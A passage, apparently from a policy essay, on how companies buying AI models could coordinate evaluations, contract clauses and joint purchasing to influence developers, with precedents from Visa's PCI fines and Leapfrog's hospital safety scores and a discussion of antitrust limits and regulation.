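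Visa's account somewhat overstates the effect of the new penalties. *PCI Compliance Among Retailers Growing* (Schuman, 2008) shows that compliance had already reached 36% by December 2006, the month Visa announced them. Compliance rose by about 2.7 percentage points per month before the announcement and 3.4 per month afterwards. But the earlier rise was not voluntary either, because Visa was already fining banks, a total of $4.6 million in 2006 according to Finextra. The compliance figures count merchants that passed the checks, not thefts of card details.

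Most shops could not afford to stop taking Visa cards, but an AI developer can often replace a customer who makes unwelcome demands. A cloud provider that controlled a large share of a developer's sales would come closest to having Visa's leverage. An individual company that publishes an open letter has much less.

### How buyers could act together

Sharing test results is the simplest form of cooperation. In the earlier example, comparing two models on 780 tasks took 260 hours of staff time. If 20 companies with similar work split the grading, each would spend 13 hours. They could publish the scores but keep the tasks private. They could also share the detailed results only with companies that helped grade, which would discourage free-riding.

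Companies could also adopt common contract clauses. A vendor can dismiss one customer's request for seven days' notice of model changes as unusual, but would find that harder if 500 customers sent the same wording. Common clauses would also save the vendor money, since its lawyers would review them only once.

Joint purchasing gives buyers more leverage, because the members negotiate one contract and can withhold all their business together. Universities or city governments could do this through existing buying groups. But the members would have to agree on a model, and a university that mainly wants help with programming may prefer a different model from one that mainly wants help with admissions.

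Competition law limits such arrangements, particularly when the members are rivals. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including agreements among buyers. Sharing the results of past tests carries little risk if the companies leave out prices and future plans. Model contract clauses are also fairly safe if each company decides for itself whether to use them. The risk rises if companies agree to boycott any vendor that refuses the clauses.

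An agreement that nobody will buy a new model for 30 days would be even harder to defend. If competing banks made one, each could wait more easily, knowing that no rival could use the model to offer a better service first, but they would also compete less for customers. Each bank can lawfully adopt its own waiting rule, but that would not solve the collective action problem.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, joint purchasing is unlikely to cause concern if the members together hold no more than 15% of the market they buy in and 15% of the market they sell in. A larger group may still be legal but can expect closer scrutiny. In the example with 100 companies, a group needed 25% of purchases to break even, so a group that stays within the 15% limits might be too small to change a release date.

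### Purchasing rules and regulation

These limits are a strong argument for regulation. A law can bind every developer, cover consumer products and internal models, and address harm to people who never bought anything. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a unilateral slowdown, so even a developer that supports a slower pace may need a rule that also applies to its rivals.

Leapfrog's history also supports this argument. According to *Updated Leapfrog Hospital Safety Scores* (2013), the group reported wider use of computerised drug ordering and said that federal policy had "shown some success". Congress had voted in 2009 to pay hospitals for adopting electronic records, and such systems later became almost universal.

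Purchasing rules can take effect sooner, however, because a buyer can change its next contract without anyone else's approval. GSA's clause took effect about four months after its June draft. A buyer can also try a rule on a few contracts and correct it before lawmakers impose something similar on everyone. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept outside evaluators working inside the company even if its rivals don't, so customers could ask for the evaluators' reports now.

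Purchasing groups can also check whether a government rule works once it is in place. In 2015, Leapfrog tested the drug-ordering systems that 1,750 hospitals had installed and found that they failed to flag 39% of potentially harmful orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones, according to Health Data Management's *CPOE use nearly universal, but hospitals at risk for drug errors*.
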